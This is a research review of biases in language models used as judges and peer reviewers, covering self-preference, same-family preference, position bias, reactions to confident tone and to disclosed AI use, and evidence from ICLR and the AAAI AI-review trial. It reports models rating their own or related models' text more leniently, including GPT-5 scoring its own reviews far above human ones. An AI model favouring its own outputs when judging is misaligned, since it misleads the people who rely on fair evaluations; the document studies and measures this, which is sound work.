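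If agreement explains much of the medical result, grant proposals are a worrying case. A model that drafts a proposal often chooses the methods as well as the words, and a judge running on the same model will tend to rate those methods as sensible even if someone rewrites the prose.

Two smaller checks on recent models gave different results. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), models and clinical specialists made the same comparisons between AI tools. GPT-5.5 showed marked self-preference, and its rankings correlated at −0.20 with the specialists', compared with 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used only two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, which is too few to settle the question. They scored explanations of how parts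 of a neural network work. Each gave its own model slightly higher marks for accuracy, but GPT-5.4 gave its own descriptions 0.48 for quality, while Gemini gave them 0.58.

### Models from the same family

A judge may also favour text from other models in its family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* with four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and never gave a judge its own text.

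The gap between a judge's support for its own model family's answers and its support for other families' answers mostly tracked how good each family's answers were, with a correlation of 0.95. Qwen had a bias of 16 points by this measure and Yi had none, but Qwen also wrote the best answers, so all the judges, including Qwen, favoured them.

Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three, a lift of 7.6 points. Yi's answers got the same lift, with 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Yi's bias had not shown up before because its answers were weak. All four families had a lift, from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, averaging 6.7. The effect did not shrink when the analysis controlled for human verdicts on the same pairs, although the two human annotators agreed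 on only two thirds of them. Much of the effect was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge, which matters for other preferences too.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, found a similar pattern in a task that should leave less room for taste. Nine AI judges marked short medical answers as correct or incorrect, and a panel of ten physicians supplied the reference marks. Four of the five models that had written answers marked their own more leniently than judges from other families did, and five of six comparisons within a family also showed a lift. Żatuchin puts the lift at 6.6 points in the GPT family and 11.5 in the Gemma family. In Żatuchin's own grids, the only two models from one developer, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rated each other's text slightly lower than expected, but one pair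 is weak evidence about families.

The pattern extends to models that handle images. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, 2026) had 12 such models caption 4,500 pictures and score one another's captions as well as their own. After they adjusted the scores for how lenient each judge was and how good each model's captions were, all 12 models still favoured their own. In one caption, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook some wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who wasn't there. It gave that caption full marks, while most of the other judges scored it below their usual level.

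The size of this effect is hard to compare with the others because Koyama and colleagues report it in standard deviations, from 0.49 to 3.02. When judges nearly agree about a writer, a tiny difference in marks can amount to several standard deviations. They also found suggestive evidence that models favour others in the same family. Models built on Qwen tended to favour one another, and LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors whose developers had reused parts of its training pipeline. Shared training material may therefore be one reason models have similar preferences.

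*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the main study to find that judges do not consistently favour or disfavour their own answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models from 0 to 10, and Yang and colleagues kept only pairs whose scores differed by 0.25 or less. They compared how often a judge picked its own answer with how often it picked a given answer in similar pairs by other models. Eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models and three were close to neutral. The results ranged from +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

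These scores may not measure self-preference alone. The method keeps the judge fixed and changes the text, the same comparison that gave a misleading result in the family study. Matching answers on their scores from GPT-5 and Gemini removes differences in quality as rated by those two models, but not differences in other qualities that affect judges' choices. If most judges favour LongCat's answers more than the matching scores predict, LongCat will seem to favour itself even if it has no special preference for its own text. Claude's negative self-preference score could likewise mean that AI judges in general favour its answers less. Checking how the other 19 judges rated the same answers would show which explanation is right.

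### How position bias distorts these figures

All of these estimates depend on how each study handled position bias, which is often larger than the preferences being measured. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the judges picked the first answer 77.8% of the time, and 55.4% of verdicts flipped when the order changed, ranging from 42.1% for Qwen to 78.8% for Gemma. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that three commercial models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, flipped in more than 45% of cases. In the runs that Żatuchin could check, judges chose the first text between 11% and 92% of the time.

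Indecision alone cannot explain a flip rate above 50%. If a judge picks one of the texts with probability p each time, regardless of order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 0.5. A judge that ignored the content and picked whichever text came first about 88% of the time would have Gemma's flip rate of 78.8%.

As in the Laurito study, position bias probably hid some of the real preference, because Awuni and colleagues counted each flipped verdict as a tie. When they counted only the pairs with consistent verdicts, the average family effect rose from 6.7 points to 21.1. Some judges contributed a disproportionate share of those pairs, so 21.1 is probably too high for judges in general, but it suggests that 6.7 is an underestimate.

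The problem can also make an unreliable judge look fair. Yang and colleagues counted a choice only if the judge made it in both orders. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own text in both orders in only 0.7% of pairs, and chose other models' text at the same rate, so its near-perfect neutrality is little evidence that it is unbiased.

Position bias probably doesn't explain Żatuchin's null result. Across the four comparisons that the records allow, the order in which texts were shown decided about the same share of verdicts on a judge's own text (42%) as on other text (41%). Order did distort individual results, however. It decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's verdicts on its own product descriptions, against 26% in the runs used for comparison. This made Llama's measured preference for its own text −19.5 points, when it was +1.9 points on the verdicts that content decided.

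### What changing the judge would achieve

Replacing GPT-4 with Llama as the judge of product descriptions would leave almost all of the preference for GPT-4's text in place. The five AI judges in the Laurito study chose GPT-4's descriptions 53 percentage points more often than people did, while the judges' extra preference for their own model's text was probably below 5 points across the three domains.

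Where the family effect is 3 to 12 points, the choice of judge matters more, especially in close contests. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel with one judge from the same family as one candidate reached a different result from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. Many proposals near a funding line are about equally good, so a few extra points for writing with a model from the judge's family could decide which get money. A funder could remove that advantage by using a judge from a family that applicants rarely write with, but there may be no good judge left if most applicants use the same few models as the funder.

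The two kinds of taste also put different selection pressures on writing. To exploit a private taste, authors have to find out which model the funder uses, and their effort is wasted if the funder switches models the following year. With a shared taste, the same writing does well every year whichever model is the judge, so authors can benefit without knowing anything about it.

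## Which features of a text move an AI judge?

In most of these tests the judges were not told who wrote each text, so they must have been responding to something in the text itself. It could be familiarity, meaning that judges prefer text they can easily predict, or it could be style, such as length or a confident tone. Statements about who wrote a text also affect judges, even when the text stays the same.

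### Familiar text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a given model. The model reads one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives each token a probability based on everything before it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text. The text's perplexity is 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. If all three probabilities had been 1/2, the perplexity would be 2.

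Models tend to pick likely tokens when they write, so a model usually assigns high probability to its own text. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) proposed that this explains self-preference, because judges favour text to which they assign high probability, whoever wrote it.

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between answers from two models. As a judge, GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they had preferred the other model's. To look for a cause, the researchers grouped the pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with the voters' in each group. Four of six open models favoured the low-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and to about the same degree whether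 or not one of the answers was the judge's own.

The team could not test this account on GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because they could not obtain its perplexities. If the account is right, it might also explain why different judges prefer AI prose, since one model's writing should be fairly predictable to another trained on similar data.

Later evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. In their family study, Awuni and colleagues found that text from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge, compared with about 4 for text from other families. When they added this difference to their statistical model of the verdicts, the estimated family effect shrank by 61%. They warn against concluding that predictability causes 61% of the effect, because whatever makes a text predictable may also make it good.

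Other results suggest that familiarity leaves much of a judge's preference unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?*, a 2026 study of language bias, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between the difference in two answers' perplexity and a judge's preference, which accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. Even at equal perplexity, the judge was more likely to pick an English answer when the other answer was in Chinese than when both were in English.

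In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had judges check answers against yes-or-no criteria. They divided the rate at which judges wrongly passed their own failures by the rate for unrelated models' failures, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of texts that each judge found least surprising, the ratio was 1.48 for programming, 1.03 for medical advice and 0.94 for following instructions. If judges favoured their own work only because it was familiar, all three ratios should be near 1, so only the programming result is clear evidence against that explanation. Recognition made a bigger difference for programming, where the ratio was 1.88 when judges recognised their own programs and 0.72 when they didn't. But a judge may recognise its own work because it is familiar.

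*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on work that contained none of their own prose. Each of ten models picked 20 ingredients for a story from the same 200 pre-written sentences, and all ten then scored the selections blind. A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Yet self-preference disappeared once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges. Those two barely distinguished between the selections, giving at least 81% of their marks on two adjacent scores.

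Chae and colleagues count this against the familiarity account, because a model's own selection should be familiar to it. That conclusion seems premature, because they did not measure perplexity and no judge had written any of the sentences. Their result fits equally well with the idea that self-preference depends on wording. The earlier finding by Chen, Wang and colleagues that rewriting answers in a common style reduces self-preference also fits this idea.

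### Confident tone

Perplexity reflects every property of a text at once. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) changed specific properties one at a time. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 submissions, half of them accepted, in four ways each.

Two of the versions differed in tone. The confident one had fewer hedges ("may", "suggests") and more boosters ("clearly", "demonstrates"), and the cautious one had the reverse. The other two imitated native and non-native academic English through subtle differences, such as the range of vocabulary, without adding errors. Opus had instructions to keep every claim, number, citation and technical term, and roughly the same length. Between 57% and 80% of the sentences were unchanged.

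Six AI reviewers scored the versions separately on a scale of 1 to 10. The percentages for each reviewer in the table leave out ties.

| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Mean score, original | Mean score, confident | Mean score, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
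| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six reviewers favoured the confident versions of the papers. At an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their cautious one. Every reviewer also gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, although the evidence was the same.

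Native-sounding English made no significant difference to any reviewer's overall score. Four of the six reviewers gave it slightly better marks for clarity, where the quality of the English should count. The rewriting was noticeable, though, because when Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the reviewers to give weight to style, GPT-5.5 scored the native version higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one.

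The effect of tone comes mostly from a penalty for hedging. In follow-up tests with three reviewers, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores from all three. Removing boosters affected only Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores, and adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered their scores.

So most authors have little to gain by sounding more confident, and only the unusual ones who hedge a lot lose points. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, compared with 13.6 in the cautious versions. The confident versions scored significantly higher than the originals with only two reviewers, by about a tenth of a point.

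Whether the penalty is a bias depends on whether the cautious versions make the same claims as the confident ones. In one sample passage, the confident version has "the rewrite preserves the scientific content" where the cautious one has "the rewrite should, as far as possible, preserve" it. A careful human reviewer might also find the second less convincing. The cautious versions scored lowest on an automated check of factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1, though the hedging words themselves caused part of that drop. But caution about a result doesn't weaken the data behind it, so the lower marks for evidence are hard to defend.

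No human reviewers scored the same rewrites, and people may share the weakness. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, a 2025 study of advice to quiz-takers, found that human advisers hedged about 40% more often than language models did, and the researchers suspect that the models' confident style helped win trust. Leysen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which AI reviews repeated authors' admitted limitations far more often than human reviews did. An author who wants a good score from an AI reviewer therefore has some reason to cut the sentences that tell readers how far to trust the results.

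### Length

Early studies reported that AI judges generally preferred longer answers, but newer results differ even on the direction of the bias. In *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 comparison of ways to reduce bias, three judges preferred answers padded with filler, GPT-4o was nearly neutral and a Claude model slightly preferred the shorter version. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all of them chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges on MT-Bench, but they tested only one grading instruction and caution against generalising.

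Reward models, which developers train on preference data to give answers a numerical score, vary too. *One Bias After Another*, a 2026 study, tested five of them on school maths problems. Four were better at picking the correct solution when it was concise. One of these, from AllenAI, got 81% right when the correct solution was concise and 56% when it was verbose. The fifth, an older type of model called DeBERTa, did better when the correct solution was verbose, getting 84% right compared with 50% when it was concise.

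The largest study of research papers suggests that ChatGPT favours length. *Which Stylistic Features Fool ChatGPT Research Evaluations?*, a 2026 analysis of 99,277 journal articles from the UK's national research assessment, found that longer and more complex abstracts tended to get higher ChatGPT scores. In many fields, the link with expert scores was weaker. However, the expert scores were for whole departments, which would weaken any link with a single abstract, and the study did not test whether changing an abstract would change its score.

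*What Wins a Vote?*, a 2026 study of people's votes on French chatbot answers, warns that a longer answer may be more complete, so an analysis that removes the effect of length can also remove some of the effect of real quality.

### What human readers like too

A judge that rewards clear headings pushes authors towards something readers also want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) altered chatbot answers to 100 questions to test which features AI and human preferences agree on. Reward models were closest to people on structure, where the mismatch was about 15%. For jargon and vagueness, it was over 50%. Language models acting as judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

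An AI judge can favor vague statements and still penalize hedged ones, because a statement can be vague without containing a hedge. "This method substantially improves performance across many settings" has no hedge and hardly any information. If judges do both, they should score that sentence above "accuracy may have risen by two points on one dataset", though the second is more useful to a reader. No study has tested vagueness and hedging together on research papers.

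Some authors also try to manipulate AI reviewers deliberately, which is a matter of security more than style.

### What the text says about its author

Besides the statements about polishing and full AI authorship, Leysen and colleagues tested statements that AI had written code, helped with the research, or acted as a research agent that planned and ran the experiments while the authors reviewed each step. One of the six reviewers was Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities instead of prose. The table shows how much each statement changed the average rating, on a 0-to-10 scale, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI.

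| AI reviewer | Writing help | Research agent | Research agent, after writing a review | AI author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.01 | −0.11 | not applicable | −2.42 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19 | −0.13 | −0.37 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −0.03 | −4.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.42 |
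| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48 | −0.32 | −0.52 |

The research-agent penalty was significant for Jev, Sonnet and Argon. Statements about help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to any reviewer that rated them. The large penalty from Gemini 3.8 Flash shrank to −0.51 when the model had to write a review before giving its rating, so the larger figure may mostly reflect rating without deliberation.

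Four of the reviewers also saw versions that named the agent's model. Jev, Haiku and Flash significantly penalised versions that named ChatGPT, compared with versions with no AI, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did not significantly penalise any named agent. None of the reviewers came from OpenAI, so the study can't show whether an OpenAI model would penalise ChatGPT less.

A label can affect a judge's scores even when it doesn't name a particular author. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues took pairs of story selections that a judge had scored about equally when blind, and told the judge that each was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". The "own" label added 0.43 points on a 7-point scale, whoever had really made the selection. All ten judges scored work higher under the "own" label than under the other. Claude Opus 4.7 did so by raising its scores for work that was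 supposedly its own, GPT-5.5 by lowering its scores for work supposedly by another model, and six judges did both.

The effect was smaller for research proposals, at 0.20 points on a 10-point scale. The "own" label raised marks for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility.

This seems to conflict with the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, in which naming each answer's author slightly reduced self-preference. The difference may be that the label "your own" directly identifies the work as the judge's, whereas the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the model recognizes the name as its own. Funders and conferences have no reason to label a submission as the judge's own work, so the "your own" label matters mainly in systems where a model revises and grades its own drafts.

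### Do AI judges reward concealment?

The evidence supports only part of the argument that an author does best by using AI without disclosing it. That argument depends on judges rewarding AI prose and penalising admitted AI use.

These reviewers do not measurably apply the penalty when an author discloses that a model polished the paper, which is the kind of AI use that produces AI prose. The data rule out an average penalty of much more than 0.2 points for this disclosure.

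It is also unclear whether current judges give full papers any bonus for AI prose. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored the original papers significantly higher than even Opus's confident rewrites. This doesn't cleanly compare human and AI writing, because Opus had to delete all mentions of appendices, which may have lowered the rewrites' scores, and many of the originals had probably been through a language model already. Leysen and colleagues cite a count in which 64% of ICLR 2026 submissions declared AI use, nearly all of them mentioning editing or polishing. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that another round of AI rewriting reliably raises scores.

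Authors whose AI agents did much of the research have an incentive to understate the agents' role. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the 27.4% of papers that a single AI reviewer rates highest, then had one accepted paper at a time disclose a research agent. With the reviewers that significantly penalised the agent, disclosure raised the rejection rate for these papers by 8 to 18 percentage points, compared with a second review alone. The authors would not have to lie to avoid this. In most of the 160 real disclosure statements that the team read, authors wrote that AI "assisted" or "helped", which could describe almost any share of the work, and the reviewers that rated a statement about research help did not significantly penalise it.

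So these reviewers give authors a reason to understate what an agent did, whether or not they also favor AI prose. Authors have other reasons too. Leysen and colleagues cite research in which people had less trust in those who disclosed AI use. They also cite an estimate that in early 2025, journals published about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

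## Does the preference show up in real peer review?

Records from real conferences show no clear preference for AI-assisted papers among reviewers who use AI. They do show that these reviewers are more generous to weak papers, and that AI-assisted papers are more often weak. Most of the evidence comes from *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026), which analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three large machine-learning conferences: ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. ICLR matters most because it also publishes reviews of rejected papers, while the other two release very few of these.

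Sharma and colleagues counted a paper or review as AI-assisted if its LLM-use estimate (α) was above 0.15, and as human otherwise. At ICLR 2025, 3.3% of papers and 26.7% of reviews were above that threshold.

### The gap in the ratings

The table gives mean ratings on a 1-to-10 scale for ICLR 2024 and 2025 combined.

| | Human review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
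| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted papers scored lower than human papers whether or not the reviewer had used AI, but the gap was smaller when the reviewer had. Reviewers who used AI scored human papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference between these increases is consistent with a preference for AI-written text.

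Statisticians call this an interaction, and Sharma and colleagues estimated it with the equation

rating = β₀ + β₁P + β₂R + β₃(P × R) + research area

P is 1 for an AI-assisted paper and R is 1 for an AI-assisted review; otherwise they are 0. So β₂ is how much an AI-assisted review adds to a human paper's rating, and β₃ is how much more it adds if the paper is AI-assisted. The equation includes research area because AI use and ratings may both differ between fields. β₃ is 0.38, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.53, so neither chance nor research area explains the gap.

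### Comparing reviews of the same paper

That estimate still compares different papers with one another. For the 10,945 papers that had both human and AI-assisted reviews, Sharma and colleagues could instead subtract each paper's average human rating from its average AI-assisted rating. On average, AI-assisted reviews rated AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher than human reviews did, and human-written papers 0.24 points higher. The 0.10-point difference was smaller than the earlier estimate and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.058, one-sided test).

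They attribute the apparent preference to paper quality. To measure quality, they randomly set aside one human review of each paper and grouped the papers by that review's rating. Where the rating was 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews scored the paper 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the remaining human reviews. For higher-rated papers, the difference shrank towards zero. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of the group rated 8 or higher. AI-assisted papers therefore benefit more from this leniency simply because more of them are weak.

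A rough calculation suggests that this explains the 0.10-point gap but not all of the original 0.38. About 52% of the AI-assisted papers were in the lowest group, compared with 28% of the human ones. An extra 0.45 points for that additional quarter of the AI-assisted papers raises their overall average by about 0.11. The rest of the 0.38 disappears in comparisons between reviews of the same paper, so it probably reflects which papers happened to get AI-assisted reviews.

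An excess of weak papers doesn't explain one result well. When Sharma and colleagues estimated β₃ separately within each quality group, it was about 0.5 and statistically significant for middling papers (those rated 5 or 6), even though papers within a group are of similar quality. The same-paper comparison found no significant gap in this range (0.08 points at a rating of 5 and −0.09 at 6). But those two groups contained only 66 and 65 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a preference of a few tenths of a point, which can decide whether a middling paper is accepted.

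Among accepted papers, the gap was 0.13 points and not significant, and the NeurIPS and ICML data also showed no preference. I would put less weight on this. Papers are accepted because reviewers rate them highly, so comparing only accepted papers removes much of the variation that a preference would cause.

Even if AI-assisted reviewers don't prefer AI-assisted papers, their leniency towards weak papers can help AI-assisted work if they are assigned more of it than they would be by chance. ICML 2026 asked authors and reviewers whether they wanted conservative or permissive rules on AI use, and paired them accordingly. Sharma and colleagues expect this pairing to let in more weak AI-assisted papers.

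### Why the laboratory results can still be right

The conference data and the laboratory findings measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. In the Laurito study, a model chose between two descriptions of the same item. At conferences, people scored whole papers one at a time. A high α shows only that a model probably worded part of the review, and the reviewer may still have chosen the rating alone.

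The table probably also counts many AI-polished papers as human. α barely responds to light editing, and it flagged few papers at ICLR 2025, while most submissions to the next year's conference declared AI use. If AI judges do favor polished prose, many of the papers that benefit are in the human row, which would hide the preference. The few papers that α flags may be mostly ones whose authors relied heavily on a model and edited little.

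α also detects some models better than others. Its word lists came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so it may miss text by Claude or Gemini. And only final ratings are visible, after reviewers have seen the authors' reply and one another's comments. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that 75% to 81% of reviews don't change at this stage and that discussion tends to push reviewers towards consensus. That would make a preference look smaller, not create one.

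### Reviews written entirely by AI

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o alone review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. It rated AI-assisted papers 2.25 points higher than human reviewers had, and human-written papers 1.62 points higher. This 0.63-point difference is no evidence that GPT-4o liked AI-assisted papers more. GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, while human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers roughly 0.97 points lower than human-written ones, as the table above shows. If GPT-4o had given every paper the same mark, the difference would have been the full 0.97 points.

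Other studies have found the same inflated and compressed scores. *Gen-Review* (Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues, 2025) used ChatPDF, a tool that ran on GPT-4o models, to generate 81,850 reviews under three instructions for papers submitted to ICLR from 2018 to 2025. In the roughly 27,000 reviews written under a neutral instruction, only 35 papers scored below the acceptance threshold. The most common score was 8, a "clear accept", although ICLR accepted fewer than a third of its submissions in 2025. The scores depended far more on the instruction than on the paper. When the instruction asked for a negative review, every rating was a rejection, usually a 4.

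In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, using the versions the human reviewers had read.

| Reviewer | Mean score | Accepted papers' lead over rejected ones |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 4.3 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 7.9 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 | −0.03 |

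The last column favors the human reviewers, since their scores helped decide which papers were accepted. Even so, the scores from Qwen and Llama barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. GPT-5's scores were inflated but informative, correlating at 0.62 with the average human score.

Score compression is a bigger problem for a closed loop than score inflation, because inflation leaves the ranking unchanged. When nearly every paper gets an 8, the scores barely reflect differences in merit, and a small bonus for something like a confident tone can decide the ranking.

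The strongest models may have less of this problem. *Just Ask the Model*, a study of 60 working papers in economics and the social sciences, found that GPT-5 Pro's rankings agreed with human evaluators' rankings at least as well as the evaluators' rankings agreed with one another. GPT-4o's nearly flat scores are therefore a poor guide to how the best models now judge papers.

### Meta-reviews

At ICLR, an area chair writes a meta-review that summarises a paper's reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. About 49% of the meta-reviews for 2025 had an α above 0.15. Among papers with the same average rating and the same spread of ratings, those with AI-assisted meta-reviews had 24% higher odds of acceptance, equivalent to a chance of about 55% instead of 50%. The study's margin of error is narrower than a sample of about 19,000 papers can support, so the size of this difference is less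 certain than it looks.

The chairs probably weren't just passing on a model's decisions. When Sharma and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reviews of 230 papers and asked for a decision on each, it accepted 44. The chairs had accepted 107, including all 44. Sharma and colleagues suggest that chairs may use AI mainly for acceptances, where the job is mostly to summarise, and write rejections themselves. If so, chairs decide first, and their decision affects whether they use AI.

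AI-assisted reviews also seem to influence final decisions slightly less than human reviews do. Their ratings matched the decision 73.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for human reviews.

### The AAAI trial

Fichtl and colleagues checked the reviewing rules of 63 leading AI conferences in May 2026 and found that only AAAI had an official AI reviewer. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. Each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance), with tools for running code and searching the web. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI covered with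 donated credits.

The AI reviews contained no score or recommendation, so they could influence decisions only through the people who read them. Just 13.8% of the reviewers and chairs who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their view of a paper.

The survey drew 5,834 responses from authors, reviewers and chairs, who rated their agreement with statements about individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest leads for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). They did worse on the other three: respondents thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. The most common complaint in written comments was that AI reviews were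 poor at judging a paper's novelty and importance. Some respondents also worried that authors would start writing for the AI reviewer.

These results are encouraging, but the comparison wasn't blind and people chose whether to respond. Authors returned 2,500 questionnaires about human reviews and only 575 about AI ones, so the two sets of ratings may come from quite different people. Authors also rated the AI reviews more favourably than reviewers and chairs did. That may be partly because the AI reviews had no scores, so they couldn't get a paper rejected the way a human review with a score of 3 can.

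Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 altered papers, each with a flaw that a language model had planted. The system found 64% of the flaws, compared with 43% for a model working from a single instruction. But the scoring also relied on AI, because another model decided whether each review had caught the flaw.

### AI reviews against paid experts

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest case for AI reviewing. It used 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to give authors detailed comments before they submit to a journal. These human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same manuscripts twice, once with the same instructions as the experts and no tools, and once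 with a custom prompt and web search.

The main judge was another language model, GPT-5.5, which compared 134 pairs of reviews in both orders. With the web-search version, it preferred the AI review in 132 pairs, and its choice in the other two depended on the order, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026).

King and Worthington had an AI judge compare AI and human reviews, so they planned for a possible preference for AI-written text. They used a judge from a different developer, which guards against self-preference and the family effect but not against a preference that all models share. They therefore also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that the AI reviews kept their lead after this change and also when only reviews of similar length were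 compared, so style and length don't explain the result.

The AI reviews also contained fewer mistakes. In a check of claims against the manuscripts, 5.5% of assessments of the AI reviews' claims found an error (57 of 1,039), compared with 15.9% for the human reviews (152 of 956). This comparison used the AI reviews written without tools.

The clearest human evidence comes from three former journal editors, who each judged ten pairs of reviews without knowing that AI had written any of them. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, or 87%. GPT-5.5 chose it 99% of the time, so by the method of the Laurito study, at most 12 points of its preference would count as bias. Thirty judgments are too few to estimate that number precisely, and the editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could have preferred reviews that sounded right but were wrong about the paper. Still, the editors usually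 preferred the AI reviews too, so I find it hard to explain the model's preference as just AI favoring AI writing.

Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes two other comparisons from the same year with less one-sided results. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were AI-written, and scored the AI ones higher on five of seven criteria. At *BMJ Open*, the human reports on 119 manuscripts covered a wider range of points than ChatGPT's, and in more detail.

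King and Worthington measured the quality of advice, though, and selection depends on verdicts. Under the rapidPeer instructions, reviewers should not focus on whether a paper is good enough for a particular journal, and the experiment did not test decisions about publication. A model can be much better at giving advice than at reaching verdicts, or the reverse. In the study by Fichtl and colleagues, GPT-5 judged reviews of ICLR papers, including its own, and rated its own 6.7 out of 7 for quality and the human ones 3.5. Yet its scores for the papers separated accepted from rejected ones only about half as well as human scores did. Its lead in review quality was also smaller when reviews were measured by how many of the problems raised by human reviewers they caught. GPT-5's reviews caught more, but they were more than seven times as long, and after an adjustment for the number of criticisms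 they did about as well as a human review.

Even good advice can lead authors to write to the judge's preferences if they get it from the judge before they submit. King and Worthington, quoted by Turner, propose that journals publish an official AI review prompt and require authors to submit the resulting review with the paper, along with a letter about any remaining disagreements. Authors could then revise and rerun the review as often as they liked. They would fix real errors, but they would also learn to remove whatever else the judge marks down, such as hedging. The editor could run a second AI review with a private prompt, but that would do little to counter a preference that the models share.

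## Does AI assistance make writing and ideas more alike?

Authors who revise to suit the same judge will probably write more alike. But their work may converge before any judge reads it, because many of them write with the same few models. In most experiments, AI assistance improves people's work but also makes it slightly more similar to other people's. The increase in similarity depends largely on whether the AI supplies the ideas, rewrites the text or only comments on it.

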